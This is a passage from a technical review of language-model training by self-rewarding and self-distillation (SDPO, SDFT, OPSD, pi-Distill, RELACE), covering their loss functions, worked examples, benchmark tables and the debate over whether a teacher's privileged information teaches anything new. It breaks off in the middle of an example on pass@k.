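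Other remedies keep the source of the grades from changing with the model. Shafayat and colleagues took the majority answers from the model before training and never updated them. Training was stable and did about as well as the original method at its best. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports stable results from training on both the original and a rephrased version of each question, where performance under plain majority voting fell sharply. Yuan and colleagues argued for self-rewarding partly because they saw a frozen judge as a limit on learning, but Shafayat and colleagues' fixed labels prevented a collapse with little loss in performance.

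An outside judge can give worse results than the model's own grades. Meta-Rewarding tried a separate reward model with 34 billion parameters, and after one round the win rate was 24.6 per cent, compared with 27.9 per cent when the model graded itself. The paper suggests that the larger judge may have favoured long answers.

The quality of the outside check seems to matter more than its size. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) adjusts a judge so that its stated confidence matches how often answers are right. The researchers did this once, on answers from four other models, then froze the judge while a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on its scores. Over 25,600 attempts per run, the judge's confidence was off by an average of 7 percentage points, compared with 14 for a second type of judge built on the same underlying model as the first and adjusted on the same answers. The more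 accurate judge tended to score answers slightly too low, but its error did not grow as the model in training changed.

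## The case for letting the informed copy teach the uninformed one: self-distillation

A self-rewarding model grades its own answers without new information. Self-distillation also relies on the model's own judgement, but the informed copy, called the self-teacher, judges the answer after reading something that arrived later, such as an error message, a worked solution or a user's complaint. The self-teacher assigns a probability to each token of the answer instead of writing a grade, and training moves the uninformed copy, the student, toward those probabilities.

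Proponents of self-distillation start from in-context learning, a language model's ability to adapt to text in its prompt without changing its parameters. For example, the model may leave n out after the user complains. Self-distillation is a way to make such a correction last beyond the conversation.

### From a fixed prompt to fresh feedback

In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) trained a model to behave the same way without a prompt as it had with one. Suppose a developer puts two pages of instructions before every request. In context distillation, the model first answers many requests with the instructions in its prompt. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to give the same answers to the requests alone, so the developer can leave the instructions out.

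Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, write that early work typically used one fixed context for every request, such as a few worked examples or a set of guidelines. A fixed context cannot hold information that arrives after an answer, because that information differs from one answer to the next. The student also learned off-policy, from texts that the informed copy had written. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, add that the student learned only from the tokens in those texts, not from the informed copy's full set of probabilities.

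Three papers from January 2026, two of which share authors, changed all of this. In their methods, the student writes the attempt, the teacher gets extra context specific to that request, and the student learns from the teacher's probabilities at every token.

### Scoring the same answer twice

Hübotter and colleagues call their version Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). It repeats four steps:

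1. The student attempts a request x several times.
2. The environment returns feedback f on each attempt y, for example the error message from running the code.
3. The self-teacher's prompt contains the request and this feedback. If another attempt at the same request succeeded, the prompt shows that attempt instead, as a sample solution. The software then feeds the original attempt through the model and records the probabilities that the self-teacher gives at each position.
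4. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the self-teacher's.

The self-teacher only processes existing text, which a model can do much faster than writing new text, so step 3 adds little to the training time.

The loss adds up the KL divergence between the two copies over every position t in the attempt:

L = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π̄(· | x, f, y_<t) )

Here y_<t is the part of the attempt before position t, and π̄ is the self-teacher. Training treats the self-teacher's probabilities as fixed targets, because otherwise it could also reduce the loss by making the self-teacher ignore the feedback.

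Hübotter and colleagues show that following this loss downhill is a form of reinforcement learning. The update has the same form as GRPO's, and only the advantages differ:

- GRPO: A = r − mean(r), the same for every token in the attempt
- SDPO: Aₜ(v) = log [ π̄(v | x, f, y_<t) / π(v | x, y_<t) ], which depends on the position t and the candidate token v

A token gets a positive advantage if the feedback made it more likely, a negative one if the feedback made it less likely, and zero if both copies assign it the same probability.

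In the numbers example, suppose the student has written `range(1, n` and gives a probability of 0.9 to a plus sign and 0.1 to a closing bracket. The self-teacher, whose context includes "Don't include n", gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The advantage is log(0.1/0.9), or −2.2, for the plus sign and +2.2 for the bracket. At `return` or `list`, the student and self-teacher give almost the same probabilities, so the advantages are close to zero. Once the text reads `n +`, the self-teacher would also give `1` a high probability, so the advantages for the rest of the faulty expression are small.

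Hübotter and colleagues observed this pattern when they ran the example on the model Qwen3-8B. The two copies' predictions differed at only a few tokens, around the place where the code had to change, although the complaint contained no corrected code. The bracket also gets a positive advantage even though no attempt contained it. GRPO scores only tokens that the model wrote, and it would give `def` and `return` in this failed attempt the same advantage as the plus sign.

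### How much SDPO gained, and from what

The main test used LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming contest problems from February to May 2025. During training, each program ran against public tests, which returned feedback such as error messages. A larger set of private tests determined the final score. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9 per cent of the problems before training, 41.2 per cent after an improved version of GRPO and 48.8 per cent after SDPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. The public tests were a random half of the private ones, so these scores probably overstate how well either method would do on new problems. This affects both methods and does not explain the gap between them.

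SDPO uses richer information than GRPO and also assigns credit to single tokens. To separate the effects of these differences, the researchers made the signal coarser in stages. The full method compares the two copies on the 100 most likely tokens at each position. A coarser version compares only the most likely token, and the coarsest averages all the advantages in an attempt into one number, as GRPO does. Accuracy fell at each stage, but even the coarsest version clearly beat GRPO. Information about what went wrong therefore helped even without token-level credit, which raised accuracy further.

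The next comparison varied what the self-teacher read. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, first by the self-teacher writing its own answers before any training, then by the student within 60 training steps.

| Self-teacher's extra context | Self-teacher before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|
| Test output and error messages | 32.5 | 39.9 |
| A successful attempt at the same problem | 42.4 | 42.6 |
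| Both | 42.5 | 48.3 |
| Both, and the attempt under review | 39.3 | 44.5 |

When the self-teacher already had successful attempts to read, adding test output did not improve its average accuracy, but it raised the student's by almost six points. This may be because test output is available even for problems that no attempt has solved. Including the original attempt in the prompt made results worse. The self-teacher's answers then produced the same test output as the original attempt in 30 per cent of cases, up from 10 per cent, so it was tending to repeat the attempt instead of correcting it.

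Self-distillation depends on how well a model can use what it reads, and this ability generally improves with size. In the Qwen3 family, SDPO beat GRPO slightly on small models and by much more on large ones. SDPO did worse than GRPO on an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. Mixing the two methods' advantages, with 90 per cent of the weight on GRPO's, helped the smallest Qwen3 model considerably but slightly reduced the gains of the stronger ones.

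The two copies share their parameters, so every update to the student also changes the teacher. If an update makes the model slightly worse, its next targets will be worse too. Hübotter and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at 36.1 per cent and training eventually diverged when the self-teacher simply followed the student, whereas accuracy reached 48.8 per cent when the self-teacher was frozen at the start. Two compromises did slightly better. A self-teacher that kept a slow moving average of the student's parameters, taking 1 per cent from the new student at each step, reached 49.3 per cent, and one that mixed the current self-teacher with the initial one reached 50.6 per cent.

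Even when the self-teacher was frozen, its student learned to solve more problems than the self-teacher had solved before training. One likely reason is that the teacher's context kept improving as the student got better and supplied successful attempts at more problems.

SDPO can also work with an ordinary pass-or-fail reward, using successful attempts as the only feedback. The researchers tested this with two models on four science subjects and a tool-use task. After five hours of training, SDPO averaged 70.2 per cent and GRPO 66.6, and SDPO's answers were less than a third as long. Nearly all of SDPO's lead in score came from chemistry, where one model reached 80.0 per cent with SDPO and 56.7 with GRPO. Averaged over the other eight combinations of model and task, the two methods were less than half a point apart. The case for SDPO is therefore strongest where the environment returns more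 than a score.

### A reward that nobody had to write

Shenfeld and colleagues explain why matching an informed copy should work at all. Their argument uses the same link as DPO between an answer's reward and how much more likely the best policy makes that answer. Shenfeld and colleagues assume that the informed copy is approximately the best policy. Leaving out constants, the reward is then

r(x, y, c) = log π(y | x, c) − log π(y | x)

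where c is the extra context, in their case a demonstration by an expert. This is SDPO's advantage added up over the whole answer. On this view, self-distillation is reinforcement learning with a reward that the model's own reading of the demonstration supplies.

The assumption has two parts, and the researchers checked both on a task that requires a model to choose the right software tool and fill in its arguments. First, the informed copy must be good at the task. The model succeeded on 42 per cent of the examples without help and on all of them with the relevant demonstration in its prompt. The researchers also read 50 of its rationales and found every one valid. Second, the informed copy must stay close to the original model, or the student would have to change more than the task requires. Its KL divergence from the original was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations.

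*β-OPSD* (2026) turns β, the price of moving away from the old policy, into a setting that developers can adjust. With the reward above, the policy that training aims for is proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × [ π_teacher(y | x, c) / π_ref(y | x) ]^(1/β)

where π_ref is a reference policy, such as the model before training. Ordinary self-distillation is the case β = 1, in which the reference cancels and the target is the teacher itself. If β is 2, the target lies halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. In the numbers example, where the student gave the plus sign 0.9 and the teacher gave it 0.1, the new target is 0.5. A higher β suits a teacher that is only partly reliable.

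The formula also shows a weakness when the context is one of the model's own successful attempts. Suppose two methods of solving a problem are equally correct, and the model uses method A 80 per cent of the time and method B 20 per cent of the time. Then 80 per cent of the successful attempts that the teacher reads will use A. If reading an attempt triples the odds that the teacher gives to the method used in that attempt, the student that best fits these teachers uses A about 89 per cent of the time. An ideal reinforcement learner would leave the shares at 80 and 20, because both methods earn the same reward.

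*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* proves a general version of this and confirms it on path-finding and science questions. Self-distilled models did about as well on average as models trained by reinforcement learning, but their answers were much less varied. The loss of variety matters most when someone samples many attempts and needs only one to succeed. The result does not apply in the same way to demonstrations from outside the model. Shenfeld and colleagues used such demonstrations and found that their method still led when they allowed 128 attempts per question.

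### Learning from demonstrations without forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues studied continual learning, in which a model learns new skills without losing old ones. Fine-tuning on demonstrations tends to damage older skills. In their method, Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), the self-teacher reads a demonstration and an instruction to answer in its own way, then scores the student's attempt. A model trained with SDFT on science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn kept each skill as it learned the next. With ordinary fine-tuning, performance on each task fell once training moved to the next one.

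They also taught a model new facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its training data ended. SDFT got 89 per cent of direct questions fully right, compared with 80 per cent for fine-tuning on questions and answers and 91 per cent for the original model with the correct article in its prompt. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, SDFT scored 98 per cent and fine-tuning 80 per cent. This wider gap suggests that SDFT made the facts easier to use in new contexts.

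Another experiment took a model that normally reasons at length and trained it on medical questions with answers but no reasoning. Fine-tuning directly on these answers taught it to answer briefly, and its accuracy fell from 31.2 to 23.5 per cent. With SDFT, accuracy rose to 43.7 per cent and the answers stayed almost as long as before, because the self-teacher that read the short answers still reasoned in the model's usual way.

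To test whether the student's own attempts were essential, the researchers also trained students on answers that the same informed copy had written. This beat fine-tuning on the demonstrations but did worse than SDFT. Hübotter and colleagues made a similar comparison on LiveCodeBench, where fine-tuning on the self-teacher's successful programs reached only 42.7 per cent and lowered scores on unrelated tests slightly more than SDPO did. On-policy training therefore contributes something beyond the quality of the teacher.

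SDFT takes about four times as long as fine-tuning, because the student must write an attempt for every request. It also needs a capable model. On the science questions, it did worse than fine-tuning when the model had 3 billion parameters, but beat it by four points at 7 billion and by seven at 14 billion. Even then, it could not easily turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons first.

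The student sometimes copies the teacher's references to text that only the teacher was given. It may, for example, begin an answer with "Based on the text..." when its own prompt includes no such text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss largely prevents this, but Shenfeld and colleagues describe the fix as a heuristic, not a real solution.

Developers can try the method with Thinking Machines' *Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT)*, a recipe for the company's training service. According to its documentation, SDFT will probably work poorly on newer Qwen models that produce long reasoning, unless developers regenerate the demonstrations for those models.

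### Worked solutions in mathematics

In On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), Zhao and colleagues give the self-teacher a full worked solution to a mathematics problem and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. The student begins the problem, and the self-teacher scores the student's tokens without writing any of its own. The self-teacher keeps the weights it had at the start of training.

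Their loss puts the teacher first in the KL divergence, whereas SDPO's basic formula puts the student first. On one test with a small model, the teacher-first version raised accuracy from 36.7 to 41.1 per cent after 100 steps, while the student-first version lowered it to 35.0. Shenfeld and colleagues also got their best results with the teacher first, although their theory supports putting the student first. Hübotter and colleagues used a symmetric measure in practice because it made training more stable, so there is no agreed choice.

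In long reasoning specifically, the two copies' predictions often differ most in style. Whether a sentence begins with "so" or "therefore" doesn't affect the mathematics, but such words can produce larger divergences than numbers and operators, and thus dominate the training signal. To prevent this, Zhao and colleagues capped how much any one candidate token can add to the loss. Without the cap, the small model's performance collapsed.

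The table gives average accuracy on three sets of competition problems. The GRPO column shows its best result within 500 steps.

| Qwen3 model | Before training | GRPO, best | OPSD after 100 steps | OPSD, best within 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 37.1 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| 4 billion parameters | 61.2 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| 8 billion parameters | 61.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

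OPSD was clearly more accurate only on the smallest model. On the others, its lead of about one point depends on stopping training at the best moment, and after a fixed 100 steps it scored slightly below GRPO's best result. The stronger argument for OPSD is that it generates much less text during training. It used one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each. GRPO also soon reached a point where, in more than half of its batches, every attempt at a problem earned the same reward, so those attempts provided no training signal.

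Smaller models gained more from OPSD, which is the reverse of the pattern for SDPO. This may be because the information came from different sources. A more powerful model wrote OPSD's worked solutions, which probably contained more that was new to a small model than to a large one, while SDPO's feedback came from running the student's own code.

The self-teacher had another advantage besides the solution. It scored attempts in the model's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering, while the student wrote with thinking turned off. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* found that this difference in mode can improve the student's answers even when the teacher is not given the solution.

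### Copying an expert that hides its reasoning

Companies often train small models on the outputs of stronger ones, but some providers of the strongest models show only the model's actions and a summary of its reasoning. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, use the visible actions as privileged information. A small agent reads a record of the stronger model's actions, such as looking up a customer by email and then retrieving an order, and generates its own reasoning for taking the same actions.

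Their main method, π-Distill, differs from SDPO and OPSD in that the teacher makes the attempts. This helps when the student alone would almost never succeed. It also trains the teacher, because small models often don't know how to use such a record. The two objectives are

J_teacher = E[R] − β · KL(teacher ‖ student)

J_student = E[ (student's probability / teacher's probability) × R ] − β · KL(teacher ‖ student)

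where R is the reward and both averages run over the teacher's attempts. The first objective trains the teacher to succeed by means that the student would also find fairly natural. The second makes the teacher's successful attempts more likely for the student. Its fraction corrects for the fact that the teacher wrote them, so an action with a probability of 0.2 for the student and 0.8 for the teacher counts a quarter as much. Training maximises α · J_teacher + (1 − α) · J_student, with α between 0 and 1. Since the two share parameters, the student can improve even at α = 1, when training works only on the teacher.

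Penaloza and colleagues compared this with a variant in which the student makes the attempts and receives the usual reward minus a penalty for differing from the informed teacher. They also call this variant On-Policy Self-Distillation, though unlike Zhao and colleagues' method it uses a reward.

The expert was DeepSeek V3.1, whose reasoning is open, so the researchers could withhold that reasoning from their own methods and provide it to a competing one. The table gives Qwen3-8B's success rates on trip planning and simulated customer service. Training covered only the retail part of the customer service test, so the airline part tests transfer.

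| Training | Uses the expert's reasoning | Trip planning | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 23.6 | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | No | 27.5 | 23.9 | 6.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | No | 31.3 | 23.5 | 6.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Yes | 32.3 | 29.1 | 8.0 |
| Student's attempts, with teacher penalty | No | 37.5 | 27.3 | 14.0 |
| π-Distill, α = 0.5 | No | 41.1 | 30.6 | 7.3 |

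π-Distill beat the competitor that had read the expert's reasoning, by nearly nine points in trip planning and by 1.5 in retail. The retail lead is within the variation between runs, but it is still notable that hiding the reasoning cost the small model nothing. The airline scores rest on 50 tasks and varied by several points between runs, so they show little either way. The expert itself, with 671 billion parameters, still did far better on customer service, at 51.3 per cent in retail and 40.0 in the airline part.

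More detailed records did not always help. The researchers tried three kinds: the full sequence of actions with their arguments, the tool names alone, and a hint that the small model wrote after reading the record. For π-Distill, results generally got worse the more a record changed the teacher's behaviour, because the teacher then differed more from the student. In trip planning, some records at first made Qwen3-8B less successful. Training the teacher turned this loss into a gain, but training only the student usually did not. The variant that uses the student's own attempts usually did best with the most detailed record.

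The methods differ mainly in what the teacher reads and in who writes the attempts:

| Method | What the teacher reads | Who writes the attempts | What the student learns from | Teacher's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context distillation | A fixed prompt | Teacher | The teacher's text | Original model |
| SDPO | Error messages, successful attempts | Student | The teacher's probabilities | Slow average of the student, or a mixture with the original |
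| SDFT | An expert's demonstration | Student | The teacher's probabilities | Slow average of the student |
| OPSD (Zhao and colleagues) | A worked solution | Student | The teacher's probabilities, with a ceiling | Frozen |
| π-Distill | An expert's actions | Teacher | Rewards and the teacher's probabilities | Shared with the student |

### Long tasks with many actions

An agent may take 50 actions before it learns whether it has succeeded, and an outcome reward gives each of them equal credit. *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) uses the final observation to divide the credit. After an attempt, the model computes the probability of each action twice, once with the context it had at the time and once with the final observation added to the prompt. The ratio of the two probabilities is used only to adjust the reward. This is not self-distillation in the strict sense, because the student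 never learns to match the informed probabilities.

Suppose an agent has put a cooled cup in a cabinet. Knowing the ending raises the score for opening the fridge from 0.4 to 0.6, leaves the score for picking up the cup at 0.8, and lowers the score for examining a shelf from 0.6 to 0.3. The ratios of new score to old are 1.5, 1 and 0.5. The method divides each ratio by their average, which here is 1, and multiplies the reward for each action by the result. It then compares the weighted rewards of actions that different attempts took in the same situation, and adds this comparison to GRPO's usual advantage.

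Dividing by the original probability matters because an action may look likely in hindsight only because it was likely from the start. In an online shopping test, the full method had a success rate of 79.4 per cent. Weighting by the hindsight score alone gave 75.8 per cent, and using no hindsight but still comparing actions taken in the same situation gave 73.8 per cent.

On simulated household tasks, a model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded 96.4 per cent of the time with RELACE and 77.9 per cent with GRPO. An earlier method that only compares actions in matching situations reached 90.9 per cent, so that comparison accounts for most of the gap. The best competitor without hindsight, which maps all the attempts into one graph, reached 92.7 per cent on the household tasks and came within a point of RELACE in shopping. The figures for these competitors come from other papers, so small differences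 mean little. Hindsight would be most useful after a failure, but if a failed attempt receives a reward of zero, every weighted reward in it is also zero, and RELACE's rescoring doesn't show which action was at fault.

Self-distillation avoids this limit because it doesn't need a reward, but it has its own trouble with long tasks. In *HERO*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that performance fell when they simply gave the self-teacher a successful attempt or the final outcome. They attribute this to a mismatch between such feedback and the decision the student faces at each turn. For example, the agent in a successful attempt may be in a different room from the student by the fifth action, so that attempt offers little guidance on what the student should do next. HERO instead uses the observation that follows each action. If the agent opens a drawer and finds it empty, the model reviews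 the finished attempt and turns that observation into a short diagnosis of the action, which the self-teacher reads when it scores that turn.

*Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) also relies on the environment's response to each action and uses no task rewards, outcome labels or outside teacher. Its method, SELF, adds a second objective that trains the model to predict this response, which is the same as supervised fine-tuning on the environment's text. An agent trained this way should learn what its actions do as well as which ones to choose.

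### The user's next message

In conversation, the user's next message serves as the next observation. Kleine Buening and colleagues, whose work supplied the example about wet water, apply self-distillation to it directly. The informed copy reads the follow-up and rescores the previous answer, and training moves the model toward the new probabilities. After training on real conversations, their models did better on general tests of instruction following. Another 2026 system, OpenClaw-RL, treats users' replies the same way as tool outputs and derives from each a score for the turn and a written hint for the teacher.

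This approach doesn't need anyone to label the messages. A complaint about length should lower the probability of the padding, while "thanks" or a change of subject should leave the probabilities almost unchanged. The signal therefore comes mostly from dissatisfied users, who say more about what should change than satisfied ones do. Suppose 100 people ask for the numbers from 1 to n, the model includes n every time, and the ten who wanted it left out complain. Nearly all the signal from these conversations would push the model toward leaving n out, although 90 users got what they wanted.

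Continuing to train on new conversations would counteract this. As the model began to leave out n, some of the other 90 would start to complain. If every complaint had the same force, the two kinds would balance when the model included n 90 per cent of the time, because 10 per cent of users would object to the 90 per cent of answers that included n, and the other 90 per cent of users would object to the 10 per cent that left it out. A fixed collection of old conversations doesn't contain these later complaints, so a developer who trains on it for too long could make the model leave out n too often.

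Even at that balance, the model would disappoint 18 per cent of users, because it still could not distinguish one kind of user from another. Kleine Buening and colleagues also use their method for personalisation, where this difficulty largely disappears. A copy of the model that learns only from one person's replies can learn that this person wants n left out.

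## Whether the hidden information teaches anything new

Self-distillation may improve a model without teaching it anything from the extra information its teacher reads. In several studies from the second half of 2026, students improved even when the teacher read the solution to a different problem, or read nothing extra at all. Training may have only made it easier for the models to use abilities they already had.

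The dispute combines two questions. One is whether a student would learn less if its teacher had read different information. The other is whether the trained model can solve problems it could not solve before. The answers can differ. In the numbers example, "Don't include n" gave the model new information but no new ability, because with enough attempts it would have written `range(1, n)` without the feedback.

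### A teacher with nothing extra to read

Zhang and colleagues prepared six versions of the solution to each of 5,319 mathematics problems. They also trained two kinds of control student. One had a teacher that read only the problem, and the other had a teacher that read the answer to a different problem. The table shows how much accuracy Qwen3-1.7B gained on 384 test problems, starting from about 80 per cent.

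| What the teacher read besides the problem | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.80 |
| Another problem's answer | 1.67 |
| The right answer alone | 2.41 |
| The central method | 2.15 |
| The steps in order | 2.80 |
| A polished solution | 3.10 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 2.54 |
| The full record of the reasoning | 2.38 |

More than half of even the largest gain appeared without any solution. Including the polished solution added another 1.3 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.2 to 2.4. The interval excludes zero, but the researchers made six such comparisons. If each has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive and they are independent, the chance of at least one is about 26 per cent. After a standard correction for multiple comparisons, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

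The evidence that the solution helped was clearer in a second model, SmolLM3-3B. After 50 training steps, the student whose teacher read the full record of the reasoning scored 2 points higher than the one trained without a reference. By step 100, all the SmolLM3 students were worse than the untrained model, though that student had lost the least.

If the teacher and student copies of a model have the same parameters, prompt and settings, they give every token the same probability and training changes nothing. But Zhang and colleagues ran the teacher in thinking mode while the student answered directly, as Zhao and colleagues had done. The two copies therefore gave tokens different probabilities even when the teacher saw no reference, and the student learned from a teacher that was about to reason. The two modes share their parameters, so this training could also improve the model's reasoning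 in thinking mode, where the researchers measured the gains.

The gains support this explanation because they were largest on problems that the untrained model never solved in four direct attempts but solved 62 per cent of the time in thinking mode.

The content of the reference still had some effect. Accuracy was about two points lower when the researchers replaced the polished solution or the list of steps with one of similar length from another problem. These comparisons rest on one training run each. The best reference also depended on how the student answered in the test. When Qwen answered directly, the student trained without a reference beat the one trained with the full record by 10.8 points. But the student trained without a reference also wrote longer answers, and it scored lower than the other when the researchers graded only the first 4,096 tokens.

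### Hints of twenty words

If the student doesn't need the whole solution, a hint might work better. Tian and colleagues had a large model read each problem and its solution and write three hints, none of which could include the answer. The first named a method or theorem, the second described a way of looking at the problem without choosing a method, and the third gave only the type of problem. The hints averaged 39, 25 and 18 tokens, compared with 657 for the solution.

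The best hint beat the full solution by 1.39 points with the 4-billion-parameter model and by 1.57 points with the 8-billion-parameter model. With the smallest model, at 1.7 billion parameters, the full solution did slightly better than any hint. These figures use the best checkpoint for each test, which tends to inflate every method's score. In a repeat with three runs per condition, the two vaguer hints still beat the full solution on average with both larger models.

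A plausible reason is that a full solution commits the teacher to one path, which the student may not have taken. A hint leaves the teacher freer to judge the student's approach, while a small model may need to learn from the individual steps. However, an 18-token label contains very little about the solution, and the main comparison did not include a teacher without a reference. Tian and colleagues' teacher also reasoned at length while the student answered directly, so much of the gain might have appeared without any hint.

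Tan and Hong (2026), in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, use no outside solutions. When some attempts at a problem succeed and others fail, the teacher is given the shortest correct attempt and scores the beginning of the longest wrong one. They add this signal to ordinary GRPO. With the 8-billion-parameter model, this combination averaged 65.6 per cent on three competition tests, 1.6 points above GRPO alone and 0.8 points above self-distillation from worked solutions. With the two smaller models, self-distillation from worked solutions was still better overall. As in Tian and colleagues' results, outside solutions seem to help most when the model is weak.

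### When the wrong solution works better

The difference in thinking mode cannot explain every gain. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) ran both copies of their larger models in direct mode and gave the teacher the solution to a different problem, labelled in the prompt as neither a solution nor a hint. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 28.5 to 55.8 per cent with this solution, but only to 45.0 per cent with the right one.

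They then varied what the teacher read, using the 4-billion-parameter model. Each row after the first is a single training run.

| What the teacher read besides the problem | Accuracy on AIME 2024 (per cent) |
|---|---|
| (Untrained model) | 23.2 |
| The right solution | 30.8 |
| Solutions to various other mathematics problems | 31.5 |
| The same algebra solution every time | 35.8 |
| That algebra solution with an error in it | 36.0 |
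| Solutions to physics problems | 18.7 |
| The right answer alone | 18.7 |
| A solution to 1 + 1 | 5.2 |
| Nothing | 1.2 |

The teacher evidently needed to read a substantial piece of mathematics, but it did not have to be relevant or even correct.

Shrestha and Tessier (2026) found much the same in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, using an 8-billion-parameter model and a different set of training problems. Before training, the model averaged 35.6 per cent in direct mode on four mathematics tests. After training with a direct-mode teacher, it reached 59.5 per cent when the teacher read the right solution and 67.6 per cent when the teacher read the solution to another problem. With a thinking-mode teacher, it reached 59.4 per cent when the teacher read the right solution and 60.3 per cent when the teacher read no solution.

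Results from their smaller models provide some evidence that the solution helps. When the teacher was in thinking mode and the training problems were mathematical, showing the teacher the correct solution improved results on three competition tests for the 4-billion-parameter model and on two for the smallest model. But when the smallest model trained on science problems, it did better on all three science tests without the solution. Each of these results also comes from a single training run.

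*Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why the wrong solution works better than the right one. In some of these experiments, training pushes the student away from the teacher. This happens because Zhao and colleagues cap how much any one candidate token can add to the loss, and a cap close to zero changes the direction of training.

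For example, suppose that the next word is either "wait" or "so". The student gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and the teacher gives them 0.2 and 0.8. An ordinary loss would lower the student's probability for "wait". But each word's part of the loss is

q log(q / p)

where q is the teacher's probability and p is the student's. This is 0.107 for "so" and −0.081 for "wait". A ceiling of 0.0000001 cuts off the part for "so", so training gains nothing by making "so" more likely. It can still reduce the loss by making "wait" more likely, because that makes the negative part more negative. He and colleagues derive the target that the student then moves toward. In this example it gives "wait" a probability of 0.44, which is further from the teacher's 0.2 than the student was at the start.

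In experiments with this ceiling, the students diverged further from the teacher throughout training, while their answers became longer and more accurate. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 26.3 to 49.6 per cent on AIME 2024 as its average answer grew from 5,800 to about 13,200 tokens. Without the ceiling, the students moved closer to the teacher, and their answers became shorter and less accurate.

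They then deliberately reversed the training with a method called Teacher Reversal Alignment. Its target is proportional to p²/q, which favours tokens that the student gives a higher probability than the teacher does. For "wait" and "so", this gives 0.42 and 0.58, close to the target that the low ceiling produced by accident. A gentler version of the reversal raised the 8-billion-parameter model to 73.3 per cent. Even the full version, with solutions to unrelated problems, reached 71.5 per cent after 30 steps. With further training, the full version's answers grew to the limit of about 32,000 tokens and its accuracy fell to zero.

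Relevant and irrelevant solutions had a similar effect on the teacher. Where both clearly changed a token's probability, they changed it in the same direction more than 91 per cent of the time. The words most often affected included "maybe", "however" and "wait", which both kinds made less likely. Seeing a finished solution apparently makes the teacher assign a lower probability to hesitation, whatever the solution is about. A student trained to move away from this teacher produces more hesitation and checking.

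This changes how to interpret the earlier comparisons. Shrestha and Tessier used the same near-zero ceiling with their direct-mode teachers, so the wrong solution's eight-point advantage may show only which teacher is more useful to move away from. Ichihara and colleagues also used a ceiling. Their student with an identical teacher should not have changed, but its accuracy fell to 1.2 per cent. A low enough ceiling could cause this by amplifying tiny numerical differences between the student and teacher.

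He and colleagues' evidence supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that informed teachers never taught knowledge and only switched thinking on or off. Their training used worked solutions and answers in mathematics, and the models already had a strong thinking mode. In Tian and colleagues' tests, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 75.3 per cent on AIME 2024, evidently with thinking mode on. The best reversed student scored 73.8 per cent in direct mode, so the reversal had brought back an ability that turning on thinking mode would have provided.

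Hidden information can teach a model new facts. Shenfeld and colleagues' student models learned about natural disasters that happened after their training data ended, from a teacher that was given articles about them. The students could not have worked out these facts by thinking for longer. The doubt about whether hidden information teaches anything new therefore applies mainly to reasoning, where the model may already have most of what it needs.

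### How much of the signal is about this problem

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, provide a way to measure the two effects separately. They treat SDPO's advantage for each token as a reward. If the model's probabilities with and without feedback fit together as the rules of probability require, the rewards for all the tokens in an answer y to a request x add up to

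log [ P(f | x, y) / P(f | x) ]

where f is the feedback. This measures how much more likely the feedback becomes once the answer is known. Suppose the feedback is the right answer to a problem, and the model would give it a probability of 0.2 from the problem alone and 0.6 after reading the attempt. The total reward is then log 3, or about 1.1.

An attempt can earn this reward by working on the problem or by containing phrases that go with the feedback on any problem. In one programming example, the word "import" and the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" earned about as much as the choice of algorithm. To tell the two sources of reward apart, Shen and colleagues keep the attempt and the feedback but change the problem. If the teacher still gives a token the same probability, the token's reward had little to do with the original problem. In the example, this test removed most of the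 reward for the stock phrases and kept it for problem-specific words such as "swap" and "contiguous". It also lowered the score of "median", which belonged to the wrong algorithm.

The training method CREDIT subtracts a tenth of the general part from the reward. It had the best overall results across science and tool-use tasks, though it mostly matched SDPO where SDPO was already strong. This suggests that some of the general part is unhelpful. The results don't show how much of the gain from self-distillation comes from the specific part, because nine tenths of the general part remains in the reward.

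### One success in many attempts

Accuracy cannot show whether a model has learned to solve new problems. If a model used to solve a problem once in fifty attempts and now solves it every other time, its accuracy has risen, but the problem was always within its reach. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

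1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose that a test has two problems, A and B, and that training has the following effect:

| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

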